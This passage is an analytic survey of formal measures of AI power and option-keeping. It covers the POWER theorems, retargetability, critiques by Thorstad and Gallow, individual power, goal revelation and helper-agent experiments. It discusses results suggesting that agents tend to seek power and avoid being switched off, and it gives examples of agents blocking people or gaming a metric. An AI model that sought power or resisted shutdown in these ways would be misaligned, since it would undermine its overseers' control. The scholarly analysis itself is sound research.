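It is more surprising that random goals worked at all, and that as few as five were enough in the box world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to achieve random goals tends to stay able to achieve the goal its designers intended. This is plausible for a trapped box or a dead robot, which interferes with many goals at once. But in a world with a lot of sand, most random rewards would concern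 the sand. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Choosing the strength of the penalty, λ, is also difficult. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty was then equal to the scale, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ. The agent never finished when λ was above 1, and it began to cause side effects in the box world when λ was too low. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

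Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the same method and gridworld results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values Q with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent operates, so nobody has to guess λ in advance. It guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past errors to bound future ones. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, though, and random auxiliary goals were meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

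## Power as average success over many possible goals

Turner and colleagues' POWER scores a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many random goals, if it pursued each one as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation also uses random goals, but it uses only a handful, to judge whether an action changes too much.

### The definition

The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

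where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over reward functions. To calculate it:

1. Draw a reward function R at random, which gives every state a number for how good it is for one possible goal.
2. Find V*, the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from s.
3. Subtract R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent collects it whatever it does.
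4. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. This turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.
5. Repeat this for many reward functions and take the average.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's current state in the Doors room has reward 0.3, and the best door leads to a garden with reward 0.8, where the agent stays forever. The discounted total is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + …, or 7.5. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 7.2, and multiplying by 1/9 gives 0.8, the garden's reward. Every outcome in the four rooms is final, so the result for each reward function is the expected reward of the best button, whatever the value of γ.

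Step 2 accounts for probabilities, because a policy's expected total weights each state's reward by the chance of being in that state. If we give a button a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some new outcome, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the room's POWER changes by at most a billionth.

As with relative reachability, a tiny chance of success can still add a lot to the agent's power if γ is close enough to 1 and the agent can keep trying forever, like the prisoner with the unreliable lock.

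### Scoring the rooms

The score depends on how we draw the rewards. A common choice is to give every outcome its own reward, independent of the others and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average.

| Room | Reward from the best button | POWER | Gain over having no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | The best of 4 rewards | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dice | The average of the same 16 rewards, whichever button it is | 0.50 | 0 |
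| Long-shot | 97% of the dull reward plus 3% of the best of 4 | 0.51 | 0.009 |
| Sand | The best of 1,024 rewards | 0.999 | 0.499 |

An agent with only one button and one outcome scores 0.50, so the last column subtracts that amount. The Dice room has no gain, and the Long-shot room has 3% of the Doors room's gain, the same proportion as with empowerment and option value. The Sand room still comes first, but its gain is less than twice the Doors room's, because each extra outcome adds less than the one before.

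### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options using *visit distributions*. A policy's visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. Multiplying each state's total by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value.

Take the pair of connecting rooms from earlier, call them A and B, and start the agent in A with γ at 0.9:

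| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay there | 1 | 9 |
| Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 |

Alternating between the connecting rooms is again redundant, so the agent gets the better of two rewards, and its POWER is ⅔. On the landing with five doors that lock behind the agent, POWER is the expected value of the highest of five rewards, which is ⅚. The landing therefore ranks above the connecting rooms at every discount factor, although it ranked below them by path count from the third step on.

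POWER also differs between the two railways that have equal empowerment. It is higher where the traveller can change trains, because they can then combine the better town with the better city.

### When more options mean more POWER

The landing's advantage depends on how we drew the rewards. If the agent were certain to want to be in room A, it would do better starting there. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result about *most* ways of assigning rewards.

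A visit distribution is useful if it is the single best one for some reward function and discount factor. State s contains a *copy* of state s′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every useful visit distribution of s′ into a visit distribution of s. Rearranging a distribution of rewards means changing which state gets which reward. The theorem is that if s contains a copy of s′, then for any distribution of rewards, at least as many of its rearrangements give s more POWER as give s′ more.

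A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man shows how this works. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can have a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best result on the left | Best result on the right |
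|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Left is better in two rows and right in four. Swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's in either row where left is better gives a row where right is better.

The general proof uses the same kind of swap:

1. Take any rewards under which s′, the state with fewer options, does better than s.
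2. Swap the rewards in the way that turns the options of s′ into options of s. From s, the agent can now get at least as much as it could get from s′ before, and from s′ it can get no more than it could get from s before. So s now does better.
3. Two different sets of rewards remain different after the swap. Each case that favours s′ therefore has its own partner that favours s, and the cases favouring s′ can't be in the majority.

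A related theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, and it compares the sets of places where such an agent could end up. In the full game of Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of endings available, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid being switched off.

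Moving to the state with the highest POWER isn't always best for most goals, though. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of ¾ or one with a POWER of ⅔, but the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The first state still has more POWER because POWER depends on how much each goal gains, not just on how many goals favour the move.

### Equal weights over goals

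The theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, each representing a different goal, and gives them equal weight, just as the path count did with futures.

Suppose a corridor leads to the Doors room in one direction and the Sand room in the other, and the 1,028 outcomes all have different rewards. If the rewards are rearranged among the outcomes in every possible way, the highest reward falls on a door in 4 out of every 1,028 cases and on an arrangement of sand in the other 1,024. So the highest reward is in the Sand room in 99.6% of cases. These cases outnumber the rest by 256 to 1, which is also the ratio of the two rooms' path counts.

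Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" depends on this equal weighting, and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

### Agents that aren't optimal

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one.

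They illustrate it with two places, each with an astronomical number of buttons. On the left, half the buttons lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, a single button leads to a third outcome, another single button leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. With independent rewards between 0 and 1, the scores are:

| Agent | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every button | 0.67 | 0.75 |
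| Hasn't found the two rare buttons | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An agent that has only tried buttons at random has more power on the left, although more outcomes are reachable on the right. The same adjustment would give a novice with a Rubik's cube a lower score than an expert. But to make this adjustment, we need to know which policy the agent would follow for each goal.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorem to agents that need not be optimal. They treat a decision procedure as having an adjustable setting, such as the reward function used in training. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The one-to-one argument then shows that at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements have this effect and no two of them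 ever produce the same setting, the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

In the Pac-Man table, n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's reward with either fruit's. A rule can be retargetable without maximising anything. For example, a rule that goes left if a dial from 1 to 6 shows 1, and right otherwise, is retargetable and favours right by 5 to 1. A rule that always goes left isn't retargetable, because changing the dial doesn't change what it does.

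They apply the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player leaves the first room to explore a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave that room, so no choice of rewards could have retargeted it to outcomes elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword.

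Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to generally be more retargetable, because people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. But the result concerns the settings, not the trained agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that a reward function shapes an agent during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

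### Which distribution of rewards?

POWER can rank the same rooms very differently if we draw the rewards in another way:

| Rewards | Doors | Dice | Long-shot | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for every outcome | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.999 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and all others 0 (scores multiplied by 1,049) | 4 | 1 | 1.09 | 1,024 |
| As in the first row, but all sand has the same reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

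In the second row, each of the 1,049 outcomes in the four rooms is equally likely to be the valuable one. The Doors and Sand rooms return to their old counts. The Dice and Long-shot rooms don't, because the agent can't reliably get what it wants there. In the third row, the agent gains nothing by choosing among arrangements of sand, so the Sand room falls to the level of the Dice room.

Measured power also depends on how finely states are described. Suppose that each state in the Doors room also records one of 20 equally likely kinds of weather, and that all 80 combinations of door and weather have independent rewards. The value of each door is now the average of 20 rewards. Such averages lie close to 0.5, so the best of the four is only about 0.57 on average, compared with 0.80 before. The agent has lost no control, and its empowerment would still be 2 bits. Its measured power falls because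 the rewards for a garden in the sun and the same garden in the rain are assumed to be unrelated.

Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the distribution over goals. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER. Similarly, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the tendency to seek power is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. POWER is consistent with this in the extreme case, because under any distribution, no state can have higher POWER than one from which the agent can move to any state in a single step and remain in it.

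### Exact copies

The theorem removes the need to choose a single distribution, but it requires an exact copy. The landing with five doors doesn't contain a copy of the connecting rooms, because an agent in room A can stay there and an agent on the landing can't. So the theorem can't be used to compare the two unless γ equals 1, because then only the places where the agent could end up matter.

Randomness can also keep the theorem from applying. Every visit distribution in the Long-shot room splits the future between two outcomes, 97% to 3%, while each one in the Doors room leads to a single outcome with certainty. No swap of states can turn one kind into the other, so the theorem can't rank the Doors room above the Long-shot room, even though that ranking seems obvious. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to meet, and they leave near-copies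 to future work. When there is no copy, one can still calculate POWER for a particular distribution over goals.

### From most goals to actual goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to using the theorem to predict behaviour. He criticises the argument that AI systems would disempower humanity because power is useful for most goals.

He imagines an agent that can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values being shut down at 3, the best states on the left at 2 and the best on the right at 1, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state on the right, the agent goes right instead. But the agent acts on the values it actually has. The swapped values are relevant only if it could easily have had them, and the theorem gives no reason to think it could.

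Thorstad compares this with a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. Adding more crimes would raise that share, but it wouldn't make the man more likely to be a criminal.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we shouldn't expect an arbitrary rearrangement, but they suspect it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. So the disagreement is about how often training goes wrong and in which direction. Thorstad thinks that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be good at learning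 what people value. Counting rearrangements can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't take training into account.

Even if an agent seeks POWER, it may do so harmlessly. Thorstad points out that it could be putting itself in the best position to save whales or drink green tea. He also distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he has other values.

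These arguments are weaker objections to using POWER as a measurement than to using it as a prediction. We may be certain that someone will never rob a bank and still want to know how well she could do at a wide range of goals.

Another of Thorstad's objections also applies to the measurement. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same is no longer counting them equally, and so can't argue that agents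 will avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

The Sand room is a small version of Dreamland, and it suggests a partial reply. POWER doesn't require equal weights. If all arrangements of sand have the same reward and the four doors have independent ones, the Doors room scores 0.80 and the Sand room 0.50. The theorem remains true because it compares this distribution with every way of rearranging it over the 1,028 outcomes. Only one rearrangement in about 46 billion keeps the four independent rewards on the four doors, and the theorem gives it no more weight than any other. So we can keep the measure and ignore the majority of rearrangements, but only if we have some other reason to believe that all arrangements of sand have the same reward.

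### Random desires without copies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He gives each way the world could turn out an independent value, with the same average for all of them. An agent making a single decision is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts.

When there are more than two acts, though, the agent is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose that two acts each have one guaranteed result, a third could lead to any of 16 equally likely results, and the results' values are drawn from a bell curve. The third act's expected value is an average of 16 values, so it is rarely very high or very low. It is the best choice about 26% of the time, compared with 37% for each of the others.

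Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping choices open when decisions come in sequence. Suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of five days and may take only one. Each prize is equally likely to be the one it most prefers, so on the first day it takes the prize with a probability of 20% and waits with a probability of 80%. One first step can therefore be much more likely than another even when all the complete plans are equally likely.

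But more choices don't always mean more safety. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is biased towards playing, since that could lead to further choices.

POWER has the same bias. Suppose there are at most two rounds, and every ending has an independent reward between 0 and 1. Taking the safe option in the first round leads to a single ending, with a POWER of 0.50. Pulling the trigger leads to death one time in six, also with a POWER of 0.50, and otherwise to a state where the agent can still choose, with a POWER of about 0.66. The average POWER after pulling the trigger is 0.63, so by Turner and colleagues' definition, it seeks more power than taking the safe option. The example is artificial because the safe option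 ends all choice, while people who stay alive usually have many decisions left. It also gives death the same average value as staying alive.

Gallow defended his way of spreading probability over desires as the most natural he could find, and asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. Anyone who wants to score the roulette player with POWER also has to choose a distribution. If the two deaths are worth 0 and the other endings keep their independent rewards, playing scores about 0.51, and its advantage over the safe option almost disappears.

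## Power as the probability of reaching each goal

POWER requires a number for how much each state is worth to the agent. Heitzig and Potham instead use a list of goals, such as "be in the garden", that a person either reaches or doesn't. They designed their measure, *individual power*, for AI systems meant to protect people's power without knowing what any particular person wants.

### From goals to a score

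A goal is a set of states, and a person reaches it by entering any of them. The person's *capability* for a goal is the discounted probability that they would reach it if they pursued it. For a state s and a goal g, it is calculated as follows:

- If s belongs to g, the capability is 1.
- If s is a final state outside g, the capability is 0.
- Otherwise, the capability is the average capability of the states that could come next, multiplied by a discount factor γ.

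Relative reachability uses almost the same quantity but assumes the best possible policy. Here the average depends on what the person would probably do, so it is higher for a more skilled person.

Individual power raises each capability to an exponent ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers all goals on the list. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power.

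For the four rooms, let ζ be 2 and γ be 1, and let every outcome outside the Sand room be a goal. The agent presses the best button for whichever goal it pursues.

| Room | Sum of squared probabilities | Power with exponent 2 (bits) | Power with exponent 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dice | 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16 | −4 | 0 |
| Long-shot | 0.97² + 4 × 0.03² = 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
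| Sand | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The Sand room scores minus infinity because the agent can't reach any goal there. With exponent 1, the other three scores are the logarithms of 4, 1 and 1.09, which were also these rooms' POWER scores when one outcome was worth 1 and all others were worth 0.

A room with a single button offers no choice, and it would score 0 if its one certain outcome were a goal. With exponent 2, the Long-shot room scores slightly below 0, because the 3% uncertainty about the dull outcome reduces the sum by 0.059 and the four special outcomes add back only 0.004. The Long-shot room scores higher than the single-button room only if the exponent is below about 1.32.

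### Where the exponent comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. Those for capability leave some freedom, and they chose the discounted probability as the simplest formula that fits. The axioms for combining capabilities are stricter:

1. Power doesn't depend on how we label the goals, and it rises smoothly with each capability. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, and a goal with the same capability in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher. Power must then be an increasing function of a sum Σ f(C), with the same f for every goal.
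2. *Reliability preference*: taking some capability away from a less attainable goal and adding it to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f curve upwards.
3. Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as an extra delay would, doesn't change which state ranks higher. This makes f a power law, C^ζ, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
4. If a person plays two unrelated games at once, their powers add up. This requires the logarithm. For example, choosing a door and also a side of a coin gives eight combinations, and 2 bits + 1 bit = 3 bits.

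The last step is exact only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step away has a capability of 0.9. Reaching two such goals at the same time also has a capability of 0.9, but the proof multiplies the two goals' capabilities, which gives 0.81.

Reliability preference reverses the familiar principle that favours transfers from the rich to the poor. If a person has a 50% chance of reaching each of two goals, the squares of those probabilities add up to 0.50. Moving 10 percentage points from one goal to the other raises the sum to 0.52, and moving all 50 raises it to 1.

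Heitzig and Potham rank a choice between two coin tosses below a choice between two certain outcomes. With exponent 1, both choices score 1 bit, because 4 × ½ = 2 for the tosses. With exponent 2, the certain choice still scores 1 bit, but the tosses score 0, because 4 × (½)² = 1.

However, the axiom also applies where nobody chooses anything. If a coin toss decides between two goals, the person scores −1 bit, and if the outcome is fixed in advance, they score 0. They have no influence in either case, so individual power measures predictability as well as control.

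The axiom requires only that the exponent ζ be above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 for symmetry. Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty scores log₂ k. If the goal is instead picked at random, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. The Dice room's score of −4 is then the negative of the 4 bits for a room with 16 doors.

This argument conflicts with *coverage*, their own requirement that every state belong to some goal. Under coverage, the starting state always adds at least 1 to the sum, so power can't be negative. The scores for the four rooms leave coverage out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also leave it out, because they don't want to count a goal that is already met before anyone acts.

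Individual power is closely related to empowerment, which subtracts noise from the variety of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person making one choice, with one goal per outcome, individual power is at least as large as

max [variety − ζ × noise]

where the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. With exponent 1, this lower bound is empowerment itself. With exponent 2, it subtracts the noise twice. The bound is 4 − 2 × 4 = −4 for the Dice room, which equals the room's score, and about −0.13 for the Long-shot room, which is just below its score.

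### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. It is the amount of information that a person's trajectory gives an observer about which goal the person was pursuing:

Rev(s) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory from s. The observer knows how the person would act for each of N possible goals and initially considers the goals equally likely, so revelation can't exceed log₂ N. If the person acts the same way whatever their goal, revelation is zero.

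The three quantities form a chain:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Each inequality has its own explanation.

*Individual power sets a minimum for revelation.* Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals, and that the observer always guesses the goal that the trajectory satisfied. The guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so its probability of being right is at least the average capability. That average is at least 2^I / N, because raising a probability to an exponent of 1 or more never increases it. Fano's inequality then gives the minimum information that a trajectory must contain to allow guesses this accurate. If individual power is zero or negative, this minimum is zero.

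The goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the directed information from actions to states, which measures how much actions affect later states. Ordinary mutual information also includes the effect of states on later actions, so it would be high even for someone who only copies a randomly flashing light.

*Empowerment limits directed information.* Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, which include the way the person actually acts. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that covers whole trajectories and lets the person react to events.)

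In the Long-shot room, with its five outcomes as goals and an exponent of 1, the floor is 0.001 bits, revelation and directed information are both 0.058 bits, and empowerment is 0.060 bits. Revelation equals directed information whenever the person has a fixed way of pursuing each goal. Any randomness in the person's behaviour can create directed information unrelated to the goal.

### High scores without success

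None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of a person's controls work. The person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do so. There is also a board with seven switches, whose positions are irrelevant to all four goals. The robot can enable either the doors or the switches.

| What works | Possible trajectories | Empowerment (bits) | Revelation (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
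|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 | 0 | −∞ |
| Doors | 13 | 3.70 | 2 | 2 |

At each step the person has eight options: flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone. With the doors enabled, they can enter one of four rooms at any of three steps or never enter one, for 13 possibilities in total. Empowerment is 5.3 bits higher with the switches, and this gap grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

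The result also holds if we count only end states instead of trajectories. The person can put the board in 64 different positions (6 bits), but can end up in only five places with the doors enabled (2.32 bits). The board is a small version of the Sand room, and empowerment fails here for the same reason.

Revelation ranks these two interfaces correctly but fails in another example. Suppose an interface has two buttons, one for each of two goals. It delivers the chosen goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both, so an observer learns 0.9 bits on average. Swapping the wires makes each button deliver the other goal. The observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each button still has its own result, but the person never gets what they want. With exponent 1, individual power falls from 0.85 bits to minus infinity, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

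The person in this example keeps pressing the old button. If they noticed the swap and pressed the other one, they would succeed 90% of the time again, so the loss would be temporary. The swap doesn't change empowerment, which is calculated for the best use of the buttons. Which measure gives the right result depends on whether the person finds out about the swap.

### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the goal they were pursuing.

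States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of revelation, and individual power guaranteed 0.274 of those bits. The chain of inequalities necessarily held in all 50,000 states.

An observer would have needed 2.32 bits to identify the goal with certainty. Noise in the outcomes accounted for 1.69 of the missing bits. Another 0.14 bits were missing because two goals sometimes had the same best action, so even an observer who saw the person's behaviour perfectly couldn't have told them apart.

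The measures ranked the states in similar but not identical ways. In this setting the floor always gives the same ranking as individual power.

| Measures compared | Pairs of states ranked in the same order | Environments with the same top state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 88% | 57.8% |
| Revelation and individual power | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and individual power | 79% | – |

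The middle column is converted from the published rank correlations, which were 0.75, 0.62 and 0.58. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the top state to a coin flip, but with 50 states, two unrelated rankings would agree on the top state only 2% of the time. The state with the most individual power was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation, so it was usually a good choice even when the top states differed. Agreement was weaker with more goals and actions, and stronger when actions had more predictable results.

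As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, the three measures are more likely to agree in these environments because none contains worthless outcomes or swapped wires. The simulations also used exponent 1, which reliability preference rules out. With exponent 2, individual power would penalise noise more heavily, and its ranking could differ more from the other two.

### Choosing the list of goals

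The Sand room scores minus infinity only because no goal on the list involves sand. If each arrangement of the sand were a goal, the room would score 10 bits and come first again. The first group of axioms gives every goal on the list the same weight, so any judgement about what matters has to be made when choosing the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract general human goals from large language models, which wouldn't require data on individuals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of goals.

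Splitting or merging goals also changes the score, even if nothing changes in the room. Suppose again that the outcomes of the Doors room include one of 20 equally likely kinds of weather:

| Goals | Exponent 1 (bits) | Exponent 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Doors room, one goal per door | 2 | 2 |
| Doors room, one goal per combination of door and weather | 2 | −2.32 |
| Dice room, 16 separate goals | 0 | −4 |
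| Dice room, two goals with eight outcomes each | 0 | −1 |
| Dice room, one goal that includes every outcome | 0 | 0 |

With exponent 1, splitting a goal by chance doesn't change the total, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the original probability. Squaring the probabilities makes the total smaller after a split. Squaring therefore lowers the Doors room's score because of the weather, just as it lowers the Dice room's score because of its randomness, and the Doors room ends up below the Long-shot room.

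Overlapping goals distort the score in the other direction. If the kitchen and the library are already goals, adding "be indoors" raises the Doors room's score from 2 bits to 2.32 without giving the agent anything new to do.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in more variations than others and that some are broader. They propose to remove the choice by making every possible continuation of the person's trajectory a goal. The sum inside the logarithm, X = 2^I, then follows a recursion:

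X(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′)^ζ X(s′)

Here P(s′) is the probability that the person would reach s′ next if they tried to, and X is 1 in a final state. If there is no discounting and every attempt succeeds, the formula becomes X(s) = 1 + Σ X(s′). This is the path-count recursion, except that it includes trajectories of every length up to the horizon. With a horizon of two steps, starting from a corner of the nine-square floor, X is 1 + 3 + 11 = 15.

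| Room | Individual power with every continuation as a goal, exponent 2 (bits) |
|---|---|
| Doors | 2.32 |
| Dice | 0.09 |
| Long-shot | 0.96 |
| Sand | 10.00 |

So the proposal comes back to counting possible futures, with a penalty for those the person can't reach reliably. It treats chance sensibly, but the Sand room again scores far higher. Describing the world in more detail also still causes problems, which is partly why Heitzig and Potham rejected single states as goals in the earlier version.

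### Predicting what people would do

Measuring a person's power also requires predicting how they would pursue each goal, including goals they have never had. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model in which people sometimes follow habits and otherwise tend to choose better actions, though they make some mistakes.

Small assumptions about mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose every option on a menu is a goal, and a person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option. With k options, they pick the option they want with probability 9 / (8 + k).

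| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power with exponent 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.009 | −3.68 |

Power is highest with eight options. This matches the common experience that a very long menu can be worse than a short one, which a plain count of options can't represent. If the person were 99 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, power would be highest with 98 options. With exponent 1, power would keep rising as the menu got longer, though never above 3.17 bits in the table's case.

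An AI system that overestimates people's competence will therefore overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, and call this "wishful thinking". In their earlier version, they deliberately introduced an inaccuracy in the other direction by assuming that people expect the worst from the AI system unless it has committed itself to something better. They did this to encourage the system to make commitments.

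The guarantee from individual power has the same limitation. It applies to the modelled person's goal revelation, and to a real person's only as far as the model is accurate.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound on revelation that doesn't need such a model and allows goals to overlap. It compares how often users achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often a randomly chosen goal would be satisfied. For example, suppose there are four possible goals, users achieve their own 90% of the time, and each interaction satisfies one goal on average. A randomly chosen goal is then satisfied 25% of the time, and the bound is 1.37 bits.

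One can estimate both rates from records of interactions that include the goal each user was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system but not to train it, because a system rewarded for its own measurements would corrupt them. If the users in the example never achieved their goal, the bound would still be 0.42 bits, because the observer could rule out the goal that was satisfied. Comparing the success rate with chance shows more directly whether people are getting what they want.

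## Assistants that try to keep a person's options open

An assistant often has to act without knowing what a person wants. It can infer the goal from the person's behaviour, but it may guess wrong and get in the way. Another approach is to give the person more options and let them choose, as you might hold a door open for someone without asking where they are going. This requires a measure of options for the assistant to maximise, and researchers have tried measures based on the number of possible futures, entropy and empowerment.

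### Counting the states another agent can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained one agent, the helper, to increase the "choice" of another, the leader. They define choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the leader might be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
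- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The leader is assumed to usually take good actions but sometimes take any of the others, so discrete choice is the number of states the leader could end up in. Entropic choice excludes variety caused by the helper's own movements, so the helper can't raise the score just by moving around.

The first tests used small deterministic grids, where the leader wanted an apple but the helper didn't know that. In one, a door stood between the leader and the apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stay there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. In the other, the apple was at the end of a dead-end hallway. The helper kept out of the way when it had a long horizon, but with a short horizon and a high weight on later steps, it blocked the entrance, because a leader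 in the hallway would have had fewer places to go. This is the same problem as in the Sokoban example, except that here the helper learned the behavior through training.

Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behaviour in every setting, so these tests don't show that either is better.

Another test did involve chance. At each step, the helper received one unit of each of three resources to share between two consumers. Each consumer liked two of the three resources and picked one of those two at random. When the helper distributed the resources at random, 34% of attempts to consume something failed. The failure rate was 8% with a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences, and between 7% and 8% with the helpers trained on choice. Again, the count and the entropy did about equally well. Weighting by probability could make little difference, because each consumer was equally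 likely to want either of its two resources.

### Choice as indecision

In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, which takes the least computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55% of its maximum immediate choice and earned 94% of its maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, these fell to 19% and 4%. A helper trained to raise the leader's immediate choice did nearly as well as one rewarded directly for the apples.

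In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were rewarded for keeping its options open than when they received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the helpers learned faster from the first reward because it changed at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

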